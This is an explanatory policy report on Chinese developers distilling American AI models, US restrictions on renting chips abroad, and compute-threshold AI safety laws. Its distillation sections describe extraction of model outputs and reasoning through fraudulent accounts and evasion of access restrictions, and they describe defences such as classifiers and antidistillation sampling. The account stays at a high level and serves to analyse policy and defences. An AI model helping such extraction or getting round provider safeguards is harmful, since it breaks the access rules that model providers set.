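Outsiders cannot check most of these allegations because the evidence is in companies' private logs. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and supports chip controls, but several American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The published Chinese papers confirm that developers there train on American models' answers, but not that they used fraudulent accounts to get them.

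Chinese officials have defended the practice without admitting to the charge. They called distillation a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. By September, China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

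### The main reason, or one of several

The US official who described the Chengdu meeting told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

How much Chinese developers gain from training on American models' outputs affects how to judge the chip controls. Anthropic argues that much of China's fast progress came from American models, and that observers have wrongly taken it as proof that developers can innovate their way around a chip shortage. If so, some of what looks like Chinese algorithmic efficiency is really the benefit of American compute, transferred through model outputs. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips,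 so chip controls limit it too.

A rough count suggests that distillation could have done little to reduce the compute needed for pretraining, which used most of V3's total. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic described in February held 2,000 tokens (an assumption, and long programming sessions would hold many more), they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of V3's training data. Distilled text matters because a model learns more from each token of it than from a token of ordinary web text. Its main benefits are therefore in post-training and in letting a laboratory skip experiments that a competitor has already run.

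China's shortage of compute could explain the overall seven-month lag without distillation if Chinese and American algorithms were equally good. But Chinese algorithms may have been worse, as DeepSeek's founder believed in 2024, and distillation may have made up the difference.

In 2023, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, reportedly forbade the company's researchers to distill competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, citing The Information). Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation, but several smaller Chinese companies that it has accused have since released better models than ByteDance's.

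ByteDance is a large company and was one of the first Chinese buyers to receive Nvidia's H200 chips. If smaller competitors overtook it by training on American models' answers, those answers are a strong substitute for compute. But ByteDance is a single case, and it could have fallen behind for many reasons. It may also welcome the explanation that its rivals took a shortcut. A better test would be to train the same student model with and without a competitor's answers, but the laboratories best placed to report the result have strong reasons not to.

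Even on the official US view, distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps them take the lead. They can train on a model's outputs only after someone has built the model and given people access to it. If a company stages its release by limiting a model to trusted customers for three months, distillers start three months later, but the company also loses three months of ordinary sales.

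### Anthropic's safeguards and the move to Gemini

In October 2026, Anthropic described new defenses in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). They mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the text that the model writes before it answers. Xu's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"), from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. A student trained on only summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

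Anthropic now restricts how customers can retrieve and reuse its models' reasoning, uses automated classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and limits or bans accounts that keep trying. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company reported early evidence that the amount distillers were collecting was "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

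That is a large reduction in data, but the reduction in what a student learns may be much smaller. The student with only summaries still solved 71.8% of the programming tasks. If exchanges fell by 99%, as reasoning did, the 16 million in Anthropic's February account would drop to 160,000. That is slightly more than the number it attributed to DeepSeek and about 30 times the number of o1 answers in the Shanghai project. Anthropic's count also includes only the extraction it detected.

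Another approach is to change the text itself. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, adjusted the probabilities with which a model chooses each word. This made its reasoning much less useful for training a student model, while the model remained useful to ordinary users. The three US agencies similarly recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing why.

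Anthropic's defenses also affect honest customers. Anthropic acknowledges in its help pages that some developers had legitimate reasons to edit the parts of a conversation it now protects, and that they must change their software. It says its classifiers' false alarm rate is below 0.1%. At a rate just under that, they would still block almost 100,000 of every 100 million legitimate requests.

The defenses have also cost Anthropic sales. Distillers are paying customers, and Xu reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, giving up what it called meaningful revenue. Much of the benefit went to other American developers, because the defenses also protected their lead over Chinese laboratories. A company that did nothing would get the same benefit and keep its revenue. Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected models if other providers did not adopt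 similar defenses.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October David Sacks, an AI adviser to Donald Trump, suggested that companies' own defenses could reduce the need for the government to step in. By early December, Chinese developers had rushed to distill Google's latest Gemini models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defenses, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, which relies on people with direct knowledge of the matter. Google has since begun banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures, according to the same report as summarized in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026).

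Wider coverage could reduce leakage such as the move to Gemini. But the defenses would have to cover every provider whose model is strong enough to serve as a teacher, and hold for years, since distillers keep whatever they collect during a lapse. They also would not restrict the use of strong models with published weights, which a developer can run privately and query as often as its own chips allow.

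## November 2026: chips, rented compute and model outputs restricted together

By mid-November 2026, Chinese AI developers faced limits on three inputs at once. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder to train on their models' answers. On November 16, BIS, the US export control agency, released a rule on large blocks of advanced chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and it took effect three days later. The government and the companies did not plan these measures as a package, and each has gaps, but together they are the closest thing so far to a test of combined controls on AI.

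### Why Chinese firms could rent chips they could not buy

In 2009 the BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls. It repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent Nvidia's best chips to a Chinese firm that could not legally import them.

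Chinese firms made heavy use of chips rented abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August the US government was mapping such rentals, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to them.

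Developers had some warning of the rule. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). On November 12 Reuters reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing overseas capacity and that other firms had approached data center operators. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people.

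### What the rule restricts

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the agency collects comments. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, as with a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Officials decide on applications case by case.

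According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the score used in earlier chip rules. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between connected buildings. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a license.

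Data centers that were already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." This gives operators that want Nvidia's next chips a strong reason to comply, but operators that plan no more purchases have less reason to.

Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries, a route Huawei once used to get chips from TSMC.

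Other provisions loosen controls. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users. It also repeals the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, including an export category for AI model weights that the BIS had never enforced.

The threshold seems better suited to stopping large training runs than to stopping research. With 760 H100s, a developer would need about five months to match the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3. But eight H100s would have been enough for about half the innovations in Barnett's catalog. A Chinese laboratory could therefore rent enough chips for much of its work on algorithms without the data center's operator needing a license under the remote-access provision, as long as the data center had no other Chinese customers.

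### How much compute Chinese firms rented

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the compute available to Chinese firms from each source. It gave the totals in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would together have the same arithmetic speed.

| Source | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
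| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

By the middle estimates, rented chips supplied 36% of the total, more than any other source. ChinaTalk calls the rental figure its least certain. It is based on assumptions about known data center projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones.

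ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese firms could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centers. This objection is weak because training mostly requires fast links among the chips in a cluster, and a researcher in Beijing can start a run in Malaysia and wait for the result. Carnegie's report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models this way is also evidence against it.

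Rentals were expected to grow quickly. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China bypasses US sanctions through the cloud"), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported a projection that the overseas compute available to Chinese firms would rise from about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that projection was right, Chinese firms did not yet have most of the compute that the rule removes.

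The losses will be smaller if officials grant many licenses or if firms keep renting below the threshold. If Chinese firms lost every rented chip, they would have 64% of their April total left. If their stock of chips at home then stayed the same, by the end of 2027 they would have 39% of what they would have had without those losses. If it doubled, they would have 56%.

### What companies have said

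Tencent and Alibaba reported quarterly results in the week of the announcement, so their executives were among the first in China to comment on it. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) describes both earnings calls.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it would now take longer to train the next version of the company's Hunyuan model, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China." Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no effect on the cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can use Chinese chips. These statements suggest that the rule affects training models more than running them, at least for a company with efficient models and some domestic chips.

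Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect products and services in 2027. AI and cloud revenue rose 53% in the latest quarter, and Wu suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow to 30–45% before recovering to 50% or more by 2028. The company kept its targets for 2030. Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models, but that chips from T-Head, the company's chip division, could already support very large training runs.

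ChinaTalk's figures make it hard to believe that the last claim describes what Alibaba can do at scale today. ChinaTalk estimates that T-Head had sold 470,000 chips by the spring, with the combined arithmetic speed of only 70,500 H100s. That is about 7% of the compute that Chinese firms rented abroad. Alibaba may be using newer and faster chips, but Wu does not expect production to increase until 2027 or 2028.

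### What analysts and the press have reported

Suppliers appear to have reacted faster than the rule required. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators delayed or canceled after the rule, according to the news summary *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

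Predictions about Chinese models are less direct evidence than Lau's statement about Tencent's own model. On November 27 an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), gave an outside assessment that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot could make slower progress. The same day Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

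A lag of nine months would be modestly longer than the seven-month average that Epoch AI estimated for the years since 2023. It is also roughly what one would expect if Chinese developers lost their rented chips and research did nothing to replace them. If the leaders' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a developer that loses 36% of its compute falls back by about two months, assuming its algorithms improve no faster than the leaders'. Losing the compute that Chinese firms expected to rent by the end of 2027 would add about four months to the lag if their stock at home did not grow, or two and a half if it doubled.

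### Substitutes still available

Chinese firms can still use domestic chips, but probably not enough of them to replace the compute they rented. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei's flagship site will stay far behind the largest American one until at least 2028. Tencent's experience suggests that firms will use Chinese chips to run models and save their Nvidia chips for training. Moving Nvidia chips from running models to training increases a company's training compute without any new invention.

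Smuggling remains another source of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a middle estimate of 660,000. SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which would be about 1.2 million chips at the H100's power consumption. Part of its evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. Many of these servers are ordinary ones, but Nanos and colleagues infer from high average prices that a meaningful share contain AI chips.

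The rule also leaves lawful routes to compute. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. The recommender exemption could also help companies that run both video apps and AI laboratories. To apply the exemption, an operator would have to know what its customer was running on the chips, and the customer could switch them between its app and its laboratory.

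Developers can also look for methods that need less compute. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that industry constraints and government policy were already pushing Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress. Lau's remark that domestic chips could support Tencent's smaller, more efficient models is consistent with this.

Other laboratories' models, including Google's Gemini and open Chinese models, also remain a substitute. A laboratory that loses its rented chips has more reason to use a stronger model's outputs, so the value of the chip rule and the value of American companies' defenses against distillation each depend partly on how well the other works.

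### Why it is too early to judge

Most of the rule's effects have not happened yet. Existing rentals can continue during the 90-day period, and models released this winter will mostly reflect compute that developers used earlier. Some companies may also have hardware in reserve. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter was $12.2 billion, more than six times the figure a year earlier, though not all of that would have gone on chips.

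The measures also overlap. If a Chinese model is delayed in 2027, the cause may be the loss of rented chips, H200 deliveries, access to Claude's reasoning, or all of them. Beijing's own limits on H200 purchases add to the shortage. Some suppliers may be reacting more to the recent Nvidia spy scandal than to the text of the rule. To separate these effects, an economist would want a comparison group that lost only one input, but there are few developers to choose from.

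Executives' statements are hard to interpret because they are meant for several audiences. A company that expects to miss a deadline benefits if it can blame a US rule, and one that wants government support has reason to emphasize the damage. Alibaba has the opposite incentive when it praises T-Head's chips, because it plans to list that division on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Lau's admission about Hunyuan deserves somewhat more weight because it was bad news for Tencent's own investors, but he did not say how long the delay would be.

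Even a precise measurement of the first year's slowdown would reveal little about the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If compute has the two-thirds weight that AI developers' spending suggests, research output would fall as follows.

| Compute remaining | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% (April rentals lost) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 39% (projected 2027 rentals lost, stock at home unchanged) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

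The three results in the first row are too close to tell apart with real data. Those in the second row are a little further apart, but distinguishing them would require knowing each laboratory's compute loss to within a few percentage points, and ChinaTalk's total could be too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5.

Policy may change before the evidence is available. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a middle path between robust enforcement and a transactional approach to China the most likely outcome. Case-by-case licensing would suit that path because officials could loosen the restriction without rewriting the rule.

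### Evidence to look for in 2027

If Chinese developers have lost most of their rented compute by late 2027 but their models are still about seven months behind American ones, something has compensated for the loss. If the gap has grown to between nine and eleven months, the loss of compute alone could explain it.

A stable gap would not prove that research was responsible. Trade data could help rule out smuggling, because a rise in expensive servers reaching China through Malaysia or Indonesia would suggest that restricted chips were still getting through. If the BIS publishes the number of licenses it grants, that figure would show how much lawful renting continues. Contracts for just under 760 H100s would suggest that firms were renting in smaller blocks.

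Chip-hours would be better evidence of invention. DeepSeek published them for V3, and other Chinese laboratories could do the same for new models. If the compute Chinese laboratories need for a given level of capability falls much faster than the usual threefold a year, while the compute American laboratories need does not, the shortage is probably prompting compute-saving research. Distillation could produce a similar pattern, so the best evidence would come from models whose developers disclose the sources of their training data.

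The subjects of Chinese papers may also show whether the shortage is directing research. Tencent's executives expect the rule to slow training but not the running of finished models, so if the shortage is directing research, Chinese work on efficient training should increase more than work on efficient use. Each topic's share of papers would again be more useful than the count. More work on training with Huawei's or Alibaba's chips would mean that inventors were improving the input they still had, as British machine makers did with Indian cotton.

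Comparing companies could help separate the effects of losing compute from the effects of losing model outputs. Alibaba and ByteDance both seem to have relied on rented chips. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distillation on a huge scale, while ByteDance reportedly banned the practice in 2023. If Alibaba's models fall back much further than ByteDance's, the new defenses against distillation probably matter. If both fall back equally, lost compute is the more likely cause. Two companies are a very small sample, though, and they have different ways to offset lost compute, since Alibaba designs its own chips and ByteDance may benefit from the exemption for recommender systems.

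## Laws that apply above a training-compute threshold

The chip rules restrict who can get compute, while several AI safety laws use compute to determine which developers they cover. Once a training run passes a certain number of operations, the developer must assess the model's dangers, report serious incidents and disclose how it manages the risks. These laws don't limit how much compute a developer may use, whereas the draft treaty would cap it.

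The laws use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. If developers find other ways to make models more capable, a powerful model can stay below the threshold and its developer can avoid the duties.

### What a developer must do above the threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a planned run will pass it, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan,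 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety tests. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the order also covered data centers capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

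*California SB 53* (2025) uses the same threshold. Every developer above it must publish basic information about its new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

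New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of a frontier model and its revenue test. It gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years and pay the cost of administering the law.

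| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Extra duties for large companies | No | No | Yes, above $500 million revenue | Yes, above $500 million revenue |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Varies | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
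| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Commission's guidelines include a formula that helps to show what these numbers mean in practice:

$$C=N\cdot L\cdot H\cdot U$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is how long they run, $H$ is their peak speed and $U$ is the share of that speed they achieve. If H100s run at half their peak speed, as in the Commission's examples, 10²⁵ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, they cost about $11 million. Reaching California's threshold would cost ten times as much.

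### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

This table illustrates how quickly better algorithms could make a threshold obsolete. It starts with a capability that takes exactly 10²⁶ operations today and applies Cunningham and colleagues' estimates of yearly algorithmic progress. The lowest estimate covers only pretraining.

| Years from now | Efficiency triples each year | Grows 3.5-fold | Grows tenfold |
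|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

A developer could soon match this capability without reaching the California threshold. It could also do so without reaching the EU threshold after a little over two years if efficiency tripled each year, or after one year if efficiency grew tenfold each year.

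DeepSeek-V3 beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on most of DeepSeek's tests, but only Meta's model exceeds the EU threshold. For conventional language models, the Commission estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token of training text. This formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for the Llama model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, counting only the parameters V3 uses for each token.

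Leading developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the following months. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, was written on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5–15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

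Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on which models the law is meant to cover. To cover only the leading models, the threshold should rise fivefold a year along with their compute, from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ in two years. To cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, it should fall as efficiency improves, to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ over the same two years if efficiency triples annually. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 225.

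The EU has partly tied its rules to the frontier. The AI Act concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission says this does not refer to a fixed level of capability. On that reading, the threshold should rise as models improve. But a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon does not become less dangerous when better models appear. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

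### Gains outside the main training run

Training-compute thresholds worked best when developers improved models mainly by making pretraining larger. Researchers could roughly predict a model's performance from its compute and data, and regulators could expect the most capable models to come from the few companies that could afford the largest runs. Caputo argued in 2025 that this period might be ending. Developers were reportedly disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of text. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion.

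Developers have several other ways to improve a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on a smaller set of examples, often for a particular kind of task. Developers can also train a model on synthetic data, which existing models generate. Distillation, for example, trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

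Finally, a model can spend longer reasoning before it answers, which may make the answer much better without changing the model's training compute. For example, if a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and about two operations per parameter, a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10¹⁶ operations.

The laws count some of this compute and leave out the rest:

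| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded examples | Counts | Not specified |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Not specified |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Does not count | Not specified |
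| Exploratory research that leads to better methods | Does not count | Not specified |
| Reasoning when people use the finished model | Does not count | Does not count |

Under the EU's method, a developer that generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. But counting generation compute captures little of the benefit of distillation. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba held 2,000 tokens, and Claude used a trillion parameters per token (both assumptions), generating them would have taken about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 6% of the EU threshold. The compute used to train Claude, which made those answers valuable, would not count.

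Caputo's warning that pretraining may stop driving progress is harder to assess. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the estimate covers a period extending well past Caputo's essay, so developers have not stopped making training larger. A larger share of that compute may go to reinforcement learning, which the EU, California and New York all count. Distillation and reasoning at run time are bigger gaps in these laws.

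### Smaller final runs

Some newer models have used less training compute than the models they replaced. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. Its explanation was that OpenAI could make faster progress by post-training a smaller model than by training another very large one. It expected later models to use more compute again. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

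Meta reported using about 2.4 million H100 hours to pretrain Llama 4 Maverick, which it released in April 2025, compared with 30.84 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Maverick did better on most of the tests that Meta published. Assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed, pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for Maverick and 5.5 × 10²⁵ for the older model. Maverick therefore appears to fall below the EU threshold and the older model above it, at least before counting post-training. Meta also trained Maverick to imitate Behemoth, a much larger model that it did not release at the time. Under the EU guidelines, Meta would have to count the compute that Behemoth used to generate training data for Maverick, but not the compute used to train Behemoth.

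The thresholds probably did not cause these choices. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, almost a year before the EU's duties began to apply, and mixture of experts and distillation save money with or without a law. The duties also added little burden for the largest companies. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice. A company that spends billions of dollars on compute every quarter would have little reason to weaken a model to avoid this paperwork.

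If developers were avoiding the thresholds, many models should sit just below them, as Japanese cars clustered at the weights where fuel economy targets became easier. Nobody appears to have published a test for this clustering in AI models. It would be difficult because most leading AI developers do not publish their training compute, and developers below the thresholds have no duty to report it, whereas Ito and Sallee had official weights for every car model.

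Even honestly reported figures may be too imprecise to show whether a developer has crossed the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer that reported 8 × 10²⁴ operations might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Developers can also choose their estimation method, so one near the threshold could pick whichever method keeps it below. For Llama 3.1, counting parameters and tokens gives 3.6 × 10²⁵, while counting chip-hours at half speed gives 5.5 × 10²⁵.

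If bunching appears, it is more likely near the EU's 10²⁵ operations than near California's 10²⁶, because the EU can impose larger fines and its duties would burden smaller developers more. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold for the sake of local companies.

### Ways to repair a compute threshold

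Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable approach for now. In the EU, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs.

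The Commission's power to exempt or designate individual models works better for models that the threshold covers unnecessarily than for those it misses. The developer of a covered model has a reason to argue for an exemption, although it must keep complying while the Commission decides. The developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no reason to come forward, so the Commission must find the model some other way. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a clear cutoff. California and New York have no equivalent way to designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

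Regulators could also update the threshold regularly. The Commission can change the EU's number without a new law, and its guidelines mention better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) still listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year in February 2026, and by April the Commission had not committed to a change. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability fell by more than half between July and April.

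California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The recommendations must keep the law aimed at models and developers at the frontier, so they are more likely to raise the threshold than to lower it. The legislature would still have to adopt them.

Counting compute more broadly would make substitution harder. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier version of the New York bill that covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek-V3, with an advertised cost of $5.576 million, would have narrowly qualified if its developers had distilled it from a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. The final law dropped the provision.

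Counting all development compute could raise the total for a company like OpenAI about tenfold, since most of its compute reportedly goes to experiments. But one experiment may contribute to several models, so a regulator would need a rule for dividing the experiment's compute among them. Counting the teacher's training compute would cover too much, because even a small translation model distilled from a teacher trained on 10²⁶ operations would be assigned the teacher's full total.

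Regulators could also supplement compute with a count of how many people use a model, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This would help identify models whose failures could affect a large population. It would be less useful against a model that a single hostile user could turn into a weapon, and regulators would learn the number only after release.

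### Regulating the company

Some of these problems arise because the laws apply to individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should instead apply to the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, identified by a characteristic such as their spending on AI research and development. The legal duties could then cover how a company protects its models and uses them internally, as well as what it releases.

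Developers would find it harder to avoid a spending threshold than a training-compute threshold by substituting inputs, because spending on every input counts toward the total. A laboratory that cuts pretraining and spends the savings on reinforcement learning, experiments or researchers has the same total budget. If it was already using the cheapest mix of inputs for the capability it wanted, any other mix that reaches that capability will cost at least as much.

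Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on compute and $1 billion on researchers, and the two have equal weight in its research. If it cuts compute to a tenth and hires enough researchers to keep its output the same, its spending changes as follows.

| | Compute | Researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| After, elasticity 2 | $0.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.9 billion |
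| After, elasticity 1 | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | $10.1 billion |

A threshold on compute alone might no longer cover the laboratory after the switch, but a $2 billion threshold on total spending would.

DeepSeek's V3 fell well below the EU's compute threshold, but a rule that counted spending by affiliated companies, as California and New York count affiliates' revenue, could have covered DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and its hedge fund had spent $1.6 billion on servers.

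However, better methods also weaken spending thresholds. If in one year efficiency triples and each dollar comes to buy 1.3 times as much compute, a capability that took $100 million of compute will take about $26 million. The dollar cost of a fixed capability falls even faster than the number of operations it requires. A small company can also benefit from work it did not pay for by distilling a competitor's model or fine-tuning a published one, and its spending might never approach the threshold.

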